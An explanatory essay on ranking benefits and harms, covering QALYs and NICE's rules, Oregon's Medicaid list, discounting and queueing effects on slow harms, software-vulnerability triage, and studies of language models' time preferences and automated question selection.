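The obvious fix is to ignore quality of life when a treatment extends life. Both patients then gain ten years, and neither has priority. The health economist Erik Nord and others proposed a version of this for people who regard their lives as worth living. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American body that assesses the value of drugs, publishes an "equal value" count alongside QALYs.

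Counting every added year equally misses the difference between two drugs that extend life by the same amount when one also makes the extra years better. If one drug adds ten years at a quality weight of 0.6 and the other adds ten at 0.9, they yield 6 and 9 QALYs, but the equal count is the same for both. Disabled patients would have good reason to want the second drug.

Beckstead and Ord argue that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. In their example, Alice and Beth are dying and only one can be treated. Beth could have either of two treatments, and she prefers the one that gives her fewer years but lets her keep her sight.

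| Option | Who lives | Added life | Added QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Alice | 45 years, blind | 22.5 |
| Y | Beth | 60 years, blind | 30 |
| Z | Beth | 35 years, full health | 35 |

Y seems better than X, because both women would be blind and Beth would gain more. Z seems better than Y, because Beth wants it and it makes no difference to Alice. X seems better than Z, because Alice would gain ten more years than Beth and only her blindness counts against her. Each judgement is attractive, but together they form a cycle. Someone who held all three could pay a penny for each swap and end up back at X, having lost three pence.

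So a consistent ranking has to give up at least one of them. QALYs put Z above X, which is the discrimination critics object to. Counting years equally puts Y above Z, so Beth would get a treatment she considers worse, with no benefit to anyone else.

Beckstead and Ord also consider a system of rights, in which whoever could gain the most years has the right to treatment and chooses how to use it. With all three options available, Beth has the right and picks Z. But if the only vial of medicine for Y breaks before Beth is treated, the right passes to Alice and the doctor must treat her instead, even though nobody was going to use Y. Lotteries have a similar problem.

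Beckstead and Ord conclude that it is far from clear that health services should change the QALY approach. Given the example, critics do have to say which of the other drawbacks they would accept. But Beckstead and Ord concede that the penny-pumping is unlikely in practice, and a health service could reasonably accept a method that occasionally gives absurd results if it prevents a common unfairness.

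Schneider proposes a smaller repair, in which no added year counts as a loss. Suppose a treatment gives two patients ten more years each, at weights of 0.2 and 0.4, and costs an extra £38,000 per patient. (Schneider gives £19,000, but the published results follow only from the higher figure.) The average gain is 3 QALYs, at about £12,700 each. If a third patient with a weight of −0.1 joins the group, the average falls to 1.67 and the cost rises to £22,800 per QALY, above the £20,000 limit in Schneider's example. All three could then lose the treatment. Setting the third patient's weight to zero lowers the cost to £19,000 per QALY. This removes the judgement that someone would be better off dead, but does not change the gap between 6 and 10.

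### Extra weight for severity or age

Other repairs keep the quality weights and multiply the QALYs of people the service wants to favour. Since 2022 NICE has done this for severe conditions. *A guide to calculating severity shortfall for NICE evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) describes the two measures of severity, which both compare the QALYs patients can expect under current care with those of other people of the same age and sex. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs lost, and the proportional shortfall is the fraction lost. NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher multiplier.

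| Multiplier | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 |

In Wailoo's example, patients aged 20 will live to 70 at a quality of life of 0.5, which gives them 25 more QALYs. Healthy people of the same age would live to 80 and have 60. The absolute shortfall is 35 QALYs, which would earn the 1.7 multiplier, and the proportional shortfall is 0.58. But NICE gives later years less weight, discounting them at 3.5% a year, which reduces the absolute shortfall to about 13 and the multiplier to 1.2.

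A service that uses such multipliers accepts less total health for the sake of the worst off. The multipliers don't settle the disability objection. Both dying patients would lose all their remaining health without treatment, so both get the 1.7 multiplier, and gains of 10 and 6 QALYs become 17 and 10.2.

The size of the multipliers is also hard to justify. NICE designed them to cost no more overall than the rule for end-of-life treatments that they replaced. *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, an industry-funded report by the Office of Health Economics, surveyed 990 people and suggests that the public would set different cut-offs. The extra value levelled off at about 1.7 once patients had lost 65% of their expected QALYs. NICE gives no extra weight for this share, called proportional shortfall, until it reaches 85%. NICE's *Questions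 from the public* (2026) reports that NICE and the health department have commissioned a larger study, which is useful because drug companies would gain from lower cut-offs.

Age is more contentious. Harris complained that QALYs are ageist, since younger people usually have more years to gain. The "fair innings" argument justifies favouring the young on the grounds that everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan, and those who have already had one have less claim to extra years. In 1997 the economist Alan Williams, a leading advocate of QALYs, proposed measuring this span in lifetime QALYs. This would also favour people with lifelong disabilities, whose totals fall short. NICE's shortfall measure covers only future health, so it ignores a lifetime of poor health before the illness.

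The weakness of fair innings is that age is a rough guide to what a person has had from life. *Healthcare Priorities* objects to the idea of a "complete life" because some people reach old age without having had the opportunities that supposedly make a life complete. A defender can reply that all large health systems have to rely on rough indicators, and that correcting for age will be right more often than ignoring it.

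The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, once had age weights of a different kind. DALYs measure health lost to illness and early death, and the Global Burden of Disease study has used them since the 1990s to compare diseases across the world. Its original formula gave a year at age x the weight 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x), so a year at 25 counted for about 1.5, and a year at 5 or at 70 for about 0.7. The justification was that young adults support children and the old, but this reasoning values people partly by their use to others. The study's 2010 edition dropped the age weights, along with the discounting of future years, so that a healthy year counts the same at any age. Estimates made under the two systems aren't directly comparable, and a disease that mostly kills young adults appears less important under the newer one even if the same people die.

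### How NICE's numbers changed

NICE has always set its cost limit as a range. Until 2026 it normally considered a medicine good value if an extra QALY cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000. NICE (2025) announced a rise to between £25,000 and £35,000 from April 2026, and estimated that the change would allow three to five more medicines or uses a year. It already recommended 91% of the roughly 70 it evaluated each year. The range for ultra-rare diseases is £100,000 to £300,000.

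The government decided to raise NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold, with the stated aim of improving conditions for drug companies. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* links the rise to a trade agreement. It was the first formal increase since NICE was founded in 1999. NICE's chief executive said it is right for government to decide the level of health spending in a tax-funded service. That is a fair point about who has the authority, but the new figure isn't based on new evidence about what a year of health is worth.

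On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed that it would adopt the new British value set. The worst health state has almost the same weight as before, but milder states, where most patients in trials are, now have higher weights that are closer together. Suppose a treatment moves patients between two states that were weighted 0.60 and 0.80 on the old scale and are weighted 0.75 and 0.88 on the new one. Ten years of that improvement used to count as 2 QALYs and now counts as 1.3. The value of an extra year of life for an untreated patient rises from 0.60 to 0.75 QALYs.

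NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports what happened when researchers recalculated 39 past decisions.

| Type of medicine | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| Cancer | −12% |
| Other conditions, extends life | −9% |
| Other conditions, doesn't extend life | +59% |

The last group included medicines for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. NICE acknowledged that people with some disabling conditions, such as multiple sclerosis, could lose out, but argued that the new weights reflect current preferences more accurately. It also expects little effect on access, because the 59% comes from only 11 estimates and small price cuts could offset much of the change. The drug industry's trade association is less confident. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, says the association's own review of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose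 access to some medicines. The association has an interest in higher prices, but its review matches NICE's on which treatments gain and lose.

OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* notes that when researchers ask people how the health system should treat patients near the end of life, many put better quality ahead of longer survival. The new weights instead shift priority towards longer survival. Both results come from the public, but they differ because the first came from questions about priorities for everyone and the second from questions about people's own health.

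### American law and Oregon's list

American law restricts the use of QALYs without naming a replacement. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars a federally created research institute from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to recommend care, and bars Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from using one to decide coverage. It extends both bans to similar measures that discount a life because of disability. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, officials negotiating Medicare drug prices may not treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less. Neither law prevents researchers from calculating QALYs.

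Oregon had already tried to rank treatments, and the attempt failed publicly. The state wanted its Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, to cover more people by paying for fewer treatments. In 1990 a state commission published a draft list of about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments, ranked by cost-effectiveness. Dental caps came just ahead of surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill. A cap cost about a hundredth as much as the surgery, so the programme could cap about a hundred teeth for the price of one operation, and the small benefits added up.

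The commission had followed its formula, but few people accepted the result. In 1991 the commission replaced the draft with a list of 709 items. The commissioners ranked 17 broad categories of care, with treatments for acute, life-threatening conditions near the top, and moved individual items by hand where the order seemed wrong. The state legislature agreed to fund the first 587 items.

In 1992 the federal government refused permission, saying the list could violate the new Americans with Disabilities Act. The commission had used a telephone survey in which Oregonians rated life with various symptoms and impairments, and officials argued that the answers reflected prejudice about disabled people's lives. Oregon removed the survey's quality-of-life ratings and revised the list again. A new administration approved the plan in 1993, and it started the next year.

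Oregon's critics could point to a particular line or survey because the commission had published both. Before NICE's new weights took effect, researchers could likewise rerun its old decisions with them and identify the patients who might lose. Nobody could do this with Anthropic's "holistic determination" of which software projects to scan. But a published unit can also keep old judgements in use long after they were made. Answers that the British public gave in the 1990s were still affecting NICE's decisions in 2026.

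### Discoveries have no agreed unit

QALYs work as well as they do because most health benefits make someone's life longer or better, and people can imagine trading one for the other. It's hard to think of an interview question that would get people to make similar trades between a mathematical proof, a repaired flaw in a power station's software and a new hypothesis about ageing. A funder could convert all three into money or expected QALYs, but the ranking would depend mostly on guesses about how people will eventually use them.

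A common unit is easier to defend when the findings are all of one kind. Reviewers can compare security flaws by estimated harm, for instance, because every flaw threatens somebody's systems. But they still face the problem Oregon had with dental caps, since somebody has to decide how many small inconveniences equal one disaster. For mixed findings, the commission's second attempt is a more promising model. People argue openly about the order of the broad categories, use numbers mainly within each category, and record which items they moved by hand.

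## How short time horizons and easy measures push slow harms down the list

A unit such as the QALY measures how much good a finding could do, but a ranking also depends on when the good happens. Suppose acting on finding A would save 300 years of life this year, while acting on finding B would save 40 years of life annually from year 11 through year 50, or 1,600 in all. B concerns a slow harm, damage that builds up or appears over years or decades. Acting on B would do more than five times as much good, but a reviewer who looks only 30 days ahead would score it at zero.

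### How soon a harm comes and what waiting costs

Most people would call A the urgent one. The word "urgent" mixes up how soon a harm will occur with what people lose if action waits until the next review.

Suppose a team can act on one finding a year, and B loses one year of its benefit for each year it waits. Acting on A now and B next year loses 40 life-years, while acting on B first loses all 300 of A's. So A should go first even though B is worth far more, and the team still gets 1,860 of the possible 1,900 life-years.

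The number of life-years lost by delaying B could easily be different. If B is about a building material that is going into thousands of schools this summer, next year is too late, and waiting loses 1,600 life-years even though nobody will fall ill for a decade. If the harm is just as distant but the remedy works equally well at any time in the next ten years, waiting until next year loses none.

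Priority should also depend on how long the work takes. A standard scheduling rule is to divide the harm from each week's delay to a job by the number of weeks the job takes, and to start with the highest result. Each week of delay loses about 5.8 life-years for A and about 0.8 for B. If A takes ten weeks and B takes one, B should go first, because it delays A by only a week.

Putting the immediate harm first also assumes that the team will clear its queue and get to the slower one. Suppose instead that a new finding like A turns up every year. Acting on B then means giving up 300 life-years whenever the team does it, and the benefit of acting on B shrinks by 40 life-years for each year of delay, so the team should act on B at once.

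### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

People also put A first because they count later benefits for less. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which they do so. In exponential discounting, the usual method in economics, a benefit in year t has a present value of

benefit ÷ (1 + r)^t,

where r is the rate. At 3.5%, a life-year saved in year 11 counts as 0.68 and one saved in year 50 as 0.18, which makes B worth about 606 in total. At 10% B is worth about 151, well below A's 300. The two are equal at a rate of about 6.5%.

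In experiments, people's choices often fit a hyperbolic curve better:

benefit ÷ (1 + kt),

where k sets the steepness. This curve falls quickly at first and then flattens. With k at 0.1 a year, it takes the same amount off a benefit one year away as a 10% exponential rate does. But a benefit in year 50 keeps a sixth of its value instead of less than a hundredth, so B is worth about 433 and goes first. Someone who knew only how a reviewer treats next year couldn't tell which finding that reviewer would choose.

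Hyperbolic discounting leads people to abandon their own plans. With the discount parameter k at 1, someone offered 100 now or 150 in a year takes the 100, because the delayed 150 is worth only 75 to them. Offered 100 in ten years or 150 in eleven, the same person prefers to wait (9.1 against 12.5), but changes their mind when year ten comes. A funder with these preferences could sincerely plan each year to spend the next year's budget on slow harms, then change the plan when that year begins. Exponential discounters don't do this, because they reduce a benefit by the same proportion for each additional year of waiting.

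### Should later health count for less?

HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) divides the British finance ministry's standard discount rate of 3.5% into three parts. Impatience accounts for 0.5 percentage points, and the risk of catastrophes and other unpredictable events for 1 point. The Treasury adds the remaining 2 points because it expects people to be richer in the future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. An extra year of life won't matter less to richer people, so the Treasury drops that part for health and uses 1.5%. Both rates fall slightly after year 30, because nobody knows what the right rate will be that far ahead.

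Uncertainty about the right discount rate lowers the effective rate over long periods. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, a benefit worth 1 in year 50 is worth 0.32 today, on average. A single rate of 2.3% would give the same value, although the two rates average 4%. At 7%, almost nothing is left after 50 years, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case.

Impatience is the hardest part of the discount rate to defend, because a year of life in 2076 will matter as much to the person living it as this year matters to someone now. At 3.5%, one year of life today counts as much as 5.6 years half a century from now, or about 970 years two centuries from now. The Treasury partly accepts this objection, since it asks officials to repeat the calculation without impatience for projects longer than 50 years.

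A well-known argument for discounting future health benefits is that funders would otherwise always have a reason to postpone treatment. Suppose £1 million saves 100 life-years today. Invested at 3.5%, it would save 103.5 next year. If a life-year counts the same whenever it comes, the funder should wait, but the same reasoning will apply next year, so nobody ever gets treated. Discounting health at the same rate as money avoids this. But the argument assumes that the same benefit will still be available at the same price, which is often untrue when a harm is building up now.

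A better reason to rank B lower is that somebody else may solve the problem first. If an unrelated advance has a 5% chance each year of removing the harm, and B is also discounted at 1.5% a year, B is worth about 280 life-years, slightly less than A. AI makes such advances more plausible in some fields. But the chance should be estimated separately for each finding, because a cure may arrive in time to help people who already have a disease, while no advance is likely to make up for schooling that a child has missed.

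People also differ in when they would prefer to be healthy. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* describes an interview in which people choose between having ten good years followed by ten bad ones, or the bad years first. Someone who wants the good years last values future health more than present health, the reverse of ordinary discounting.

### Official rates

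Some of the rates that public bodies have used are far enough apart to reverse the order of A and B.

| Rule | B's value in life-years | Goes first |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1,600 | B |
| UK Treasury, health (1.5%, then slightly less) | 1,040 | B |
| US guidance of 2023 (2%) | 898 | B |
| US guidance of 2003, lower rate (3%) | 688 | B |
| NICE's usual rate (3.5%) | 606 | B |
| US guidance of 2003, higher rate (7%) | 271 | A |

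The American figures come from EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The 2003 guidance used 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment. The Biden administration replaced both with 2%. On President Trump's orders, officials restored the 2003 guidance in February 2025. EDGI, a group that campaigns over environmental data, prefers the 2% rate because it favours policies that protect future generations. Between 2023 and 2025, the change in rates alone moved a slow harm like B from clearly ahead to ahead at 3% but behind at 7%.

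Britain may change its rates as well. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review commissioned by the Treasury, recommend 3% for all ordinary projects, including health, with lower rates after year 30. This would double the headline rate for health, but they also want officials to convert health into money before discounting it, and they accept growth of about 2% a year as a possible default for the value of health. B would be worth about 1,220 of today's life-years with that growth, more than under the present rule, and about 700 with no growth. The important choice would then be the growth assumption, which is easier to overlook than the headline rate.

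Freeman and Groom would also end the practice of testing several discount rates. For projects that affect later generations, they want officials to publish the undiscounted benefits year by year so that people can discuss fairness separately. This would suit triage because a reviewer shown only "606" can't tell that B's benefits start in year 11.

### How a queue crowds out slow harms

Slow harms can disappear from view even if nobody discounts them. Suppose a team can check ten findings a week and always takes urgent ones first. Two slow-harm findings arrive each week. If findings arrive at random and the time per check follows an exponential distribution (many short checks, a few very long ones), the average waits before a check starts are

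urgent wait = ρ ÷ [μ × (1 − ρ₁)]

slow-harm wait = urgent wait ÷ (1 − ρ).

Here μ is the number of checks the team can do in a week, ρ₁ is the share of that capacity that urgent findings use, and ρ is the share that all findings use. With six urgent findings a week, ρ₁ is 0.6 and ρ is 0.8. Urgent findings then wait 0.08 ÷ 0.4 = 0.2 weeks, and slow-harm findings wait 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 week.

| Urgent findings per week | Capacity in use | Urgent wait (weeks) | Slow-harm wait (weeks) | Everyone's wait, first come first served |
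|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 90% | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 7.5 | 95% | 0.4 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| 7.9 | 99% | 0.5 | 47 | 9.9 |

Urgent arrivals rise by less than a third between the top row and the bottom one. The wait for urgent findings grows from about a day and a half to a little over three days, so someone watching only those findings might think the team was coping. Meanwhile, slow-harm findings wait most of a year, with about 94 in the queue at any time.

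The last column shows that total waiting is the same with or without the priority rule, so the rule doesn't cause the congestion. It moves nearly all of the waiting onto the slow harms. That can still be the right choice if delaying an urgent finding by a week does far more harm than delaying one about a slow harm.

These are long-run averages. A team that starts with an empty queue and runs at 99% of capacity would take many years to reach them, though the trend would show much sooner. At eight urgent findings a week, the slow-harm queue never settles at a stable length. At nine, the team has time for only one of the two slow-harm findings that arrive each week, so half of them never get checked. Project Glasswing is well past that point, since candidates have been arriving more than three times as fast as reviewers can check them. Setting aside a few checks a week for slow harms would stop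 their wait from depending on the number of urgent findings.

### How defenders rank software flaws

Software flaws also wait in a queue. Those that become public usually get an entry in a shared list called CVE, for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another count had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching, though the company credits Anthropic with only 442 entries. The share of flaws that attackers use has stayed at about 1.4%.

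If defenders knew which 1.4% it would be, they could safely leave most of the others for later. They use four main tools to guess.

| Tool | What it provides | Period it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity score from 0 to 10 | None | How likely an attack is |
| EPSS | Chance that attackers will use the flaw | Next 30 days | Damage, and later attacks |
| Lists of exploited flaws | Whether attackers have already used it | The past | New flaws and unnoticed attacks |
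| SSVC | A decision, such as "act" or "track" | Mostly the present | Harm that nobody asks about |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a security flaw by how an attacker could reach it, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, and how badly it would affect the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. People who agree on those facts get the same score, which makes CVSS convenient for contracts and company policies. Scores can also include optional factors for local circumstances, but published scores usually leave them out. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) argues that security teams also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed their own systems are, and what an attack would do to the business.

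The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that learns from past attacks and updates its forecasts daily. It estimates the chance that a software flaw will be attacked in the next 30 days. That window fits the way many companies schedule repairs, but small risks add up over longer periods. A flaw with a 1% chance of attack every 30 days has about a 71% chance over ten years if nothing changes, and some hospital and factory equipment stays in use that long. The chance usually does change, because owners install repairs and attackers lose interest. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages today and wait years for a computer that can read them. EPSS forecasts don't capture that threat, since there may be no observable attack within the 30 days.

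The best-known list of exploited flaws is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. It contains few false alarms, but somebody has to be attacked before CISA can list a flaw.

SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, analysts judge whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how far essential services and public well-being depend on the system. Because the answers aren't averaged, a low rating on one question can't offset a danger to patients. But if nobody is using the flaw yet, most paths lead to "track", which means monitoring it and fixing it during routine updates.

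Defenders have good reason to work this way. Delay does the most harm when criminals are using a flaw now, and most other flaws can wait for the next routine update. The approach fails when no routine update is coming, as with an abandoned program or a device that nobody knows how to patch.

Short horizons have now affected the information available about each flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. NIST, the standards institute that runs the database, used to aim to do this for every entry, but in April it announced that it would limit the work to certain priority groups (NIST, 2026). According to ITPro, these are flaws in CISA's catalogue, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical. Flaws in the catalogue get their details within one business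 day. Flaws outside these groups still get an entry, labelled "lowest priority".

NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in its National Vulnerability Database in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but was still falling behind submissions, which had grown by 263% in five years. It moved its backlog of entries from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In August, NIST asked the public how it should modernise the database for AI-driven research (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026).

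NIST's criteria favour flaws that could do widespread damage, and NIST concedes that they may miss some serious ones. A program that only small clinics use could easily fall outside all three groups. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment, but a clinic would have to suspect that a flaw matters before it had the details to show it. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter supplies one. Submitters are often the companies that made the software, and in those cases the maker's rating stands.

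### Why people count what is easy to count

Short horizons and easy measures tend to go together. EPSS's developers find out within a month whether a forecast was right and can use the result to improve the model. Nobody can check a forecast 30 years ahead in time to learn from it, so a team that prefers well-tested measures will end up with short-term ones.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary who judged progress in Vietnam by figures such as enemy body counts. People first measure whatever is easy to measure. They then disregard what they can't measure, presume it is unimportant and finally act as if it didn't exist.

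Bisht and colleagues give the example of searching for solid materials to carry charge in batteries. An AI system can generate candidates that meet almost any target its users specify. Conductivity is a convenient target. Whether anyone can manufacture or recycle the material, and how it affects the environment, are harder to express as numbers, and problems with these properties may take years to appear. The system searches for whichever properties people chose as targets. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument because a proof checker can reliably check a proof within seconds.

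Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues (2026) of 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively and a 22% fall in their engagement with each other's work. Bisht and colleagues conclude that AI speeds up established, data-rich fields while difficult problems with little data go untouched.

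The figures are consistent with that account but don't prove it. Scientists who adopt AI early may already work in fields with plenty of data, and more productive scientists may be more likely to adopt it. The 4.63% decline is also modest, and it doesn't measure how important the neglected topics were. Still, the study shows how a choice that helps each scientist can narrow the range of questions a field studies.

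A well-documented case of a proxy doing damage comes from health care. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex conditions. The program used each patient's predicted cost over the coming year as a proxy for need. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care, so the program ranked them as less needy. Measuring less isn't an obvious improvement, though, because unmeasured criteria leave room for favouritism.

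Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised their share of the patients whom the program automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that used existing data to predict health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%. Testing only how well the old program predicted costs would not have exposed this bias.

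### The warning about leaded petrol

In the early 1920s American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to make engines run smoothly. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and the following May the US Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told it that the greater danger was to the public. He thought exhaust fumes would poison people so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before anyone noticed.

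A committee of experts then had about seven months to investigate. It compared signs of lead poisoning in 252 people, including drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious chronic disease, and recommended further research at public expense. The government didn't pay for that research, and for decades industry-funded scientists did most of the work.

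The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles from 1996. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters. By then researchers had established that lead damages children's brains at levels that cause no visible illness.

The committee looked for poisoning in adults over a few months because it had the time and methods for that. The harm to children took years to develop and showed up mainly as slightly lower average test scores. The committee identified the missing study at the time, without hindsight. Warnings that came true are easy to pick out afterward, and a government that acted on every such warning would ban many harmless things, but continuing to investigate would have cost very little compared with what the answer could change.

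### How patient are language models?

If a language model ranks findings, how much it discounts the future could matter. Researchers have mostly tested this with money. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and a different sum 1 to 60 months later. They varied the later sum to find the amount at which each model was indifferent, then used those amounts to draw a discount curve. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and larger models generally fitted one better than smaller models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models put considerable weight on the future.

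That conclusion goes further than the result supports. The shape of a curve doesn't determine how steep it is, and a test that stops at five years can't show how a model would treat year 50. The main analysis also left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve. The shape itself is in dispute. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports exponential discounting, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of its models' choices didn't fit standard discounting.

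*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire about money and found that models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than people's. The human rate in such questionnaires is extremely high, with k at about 0.013 a day. At that rate, finding B's 1,600 life-years would count as about 13. At the models' rates, they would count as roughly 40 to 100, still far below finding A's 300. These figures are unreliable because they extend a curve from a few months to fifty years, but they show that a model can discount the future much less than people do and still rank slow harms last.

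The rates weren't stable either. Asking models to reason step by step made a small one less patient and a somewhat larger one more patient. In earlier tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been less patient than people.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could respect a deadline. They offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and sometimes added a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Their main model, a small Qwen model, chose the larger sum despite the deadline about half the time, depending on which option came first. Leading models, including Claude and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in 95 to 100% of cases. The failure therefore occurs mostly in weaker models, but a developer who wants to triage thousands of findings cheaply might well use one.

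A model's time horizon is fairly easy to change. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that stressed the future with prompts that stressed the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which reason before answering, chose later rewards when the prompt stressed the future, while other models didn't respond reliably. Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted their model's choices without changing the prompt, by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity. In open-ended answers, the model talked about triage when pushed one way and strategy when pushed the other. Whoever writes the prompt or runs the model can therefore change its time horizon, perhaps without realising it.

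Choices about money are a poor guide to how a model would rank harms. Someone may prefer $1,000 now to $1,030 next year because they could invest it and earn more than $30, but a year of life can't be invested. No published test seems to have had models rank harms of known size at different dates. A simple one could present a model with pairs like A and B, change only the dates, and record where the order flips.

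Developers could also avoid relying on a model's own time preference. *EconEvals* (2025) includes a test that states an interest rate in the prompt and asks the model to choose accordingly, which separates competence from preference. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), models score a policy's effects in five-year steps up to 30 years, and the researchers decide how much each period counts. The same arrangement would work for findings. The model would estimate when the harm would occur, and people would choose the discount rate and see how changing it affects the ranking. A 30-year cutoff, also chosen by people, would still exclude finding B's last twenty years.

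## What AI systems select when they choose their own research questions

An AI system that does its own research has to decide what to ask, whereas in tests of time preference, researchers write the question. Most demonstrations of automated research reveal little about how AI systems choose questions, because people picked the research area beforehand and the best results afterwards. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, set the area only broadly, left the question to the AI and reported every run.

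### How Fujimura's agents pick a question

Four AI agents take part. A management agent (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5) fills in the instructions, restarts the work after interruptions and passes on messages, but gives no research advice. The research agent (OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol) chooses the question, runs the study and writes the paper. A critic (gpt-6-astra) comments once on the research agent's top five questions, and a reviewer (also Claude Opus 5.5) reruns the finished study from its records. The human approves the instructions and sets up access to the models.

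The research agent first writes down the three questions that come to mind soonest and marks them as obvious. It then lists at least six computing technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, looks for fields outside computer science where they would let someone make a judgement that was previously out of reach, and writes at least twelve more questions. Next come six checks:

- Does the study really need the technology?
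- Has someone already applied it, or another method, to this problem?
- Does the answer simply follow from definitions or from how the data are produced?
- Is there public ground truth to check the AI's judgements against?
- Can the agent get hold of the technology or its outputs?
- Which decision would change with each possible answer?

Finally, the agent scores each question from 1 to 5 on seven axes: impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality, unpredictability, feasibility and strength of verification. It chooses the question with the highest total on the first five. The last two don't count towards the total, but the agent has to narrow and rescore any question that gets 2 or less for feasibility.

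The five axes have equal weights, but novelty, non-obviousness and unpredictability all reward surprise, so surprise can earn up to 15 of the 25 points, while impact can earn up to 5. Suppose a question about hospital infections gets 5 for impact, 3 for generality and 2 on each of the other three axes, for a total of 14. A question about old manuscripts that gets 2 for impact, 2 for generality and 4 on each of the other three totals 16 and ranks higher. The three obvious questions also can't score above 2 for non-obviousness, so an important one can lose three points for being obvious.

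The agent assigned the scores using its own judgement, and nothing enforces them. But Fujimura wrote the scoring axes and the selection rule, so the agent was mostly applying someone else's criteria.

### What a sentence of instruction can do

Fujimura developed the system over 13 earlier runs, changing the instructions along the way. The largest shifts in topic coincided with changes to the one or two sentences that set the research area. Five of the runs show this pattern.

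| Run | Research model | Area in the instructions | Main subject of the candidate questions | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, "AI-era problems" welcome | AI and tools for it (9 of 16) | Errors in coding agents' editing tools |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, for future AI researchers | AI behaviour and research practice (15 of 18) | Checks on figures in papers about language models |
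| 8 | gpt-6.1-sol | Same as run 7 | Computer systems and mathematics (11 of 15) | Reuse of records of how models learn |
| 10 | gpt-6.1-sol | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | Computer systems (9 of 15) | Savings from storing intermediate results |
| 11 | gpt-6.1-sol | Any field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | Societal problems (14 of 15) | Measurements of PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, in drinking water |

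These comparisons were not controlled. Runs 7 and 8 had the same area setting, but the topics moved from AI to computer systems when the model changed. Runs 10 and 11 are easier to compare because the model and its environment stayed the same, but the new instructions also named different readers and told the agent not to take topics from its own resource limits. That rule was a response to run 10, in which 7 of the 15 questions were about storage, compression and similar constraints, like those its instructions had imposed.

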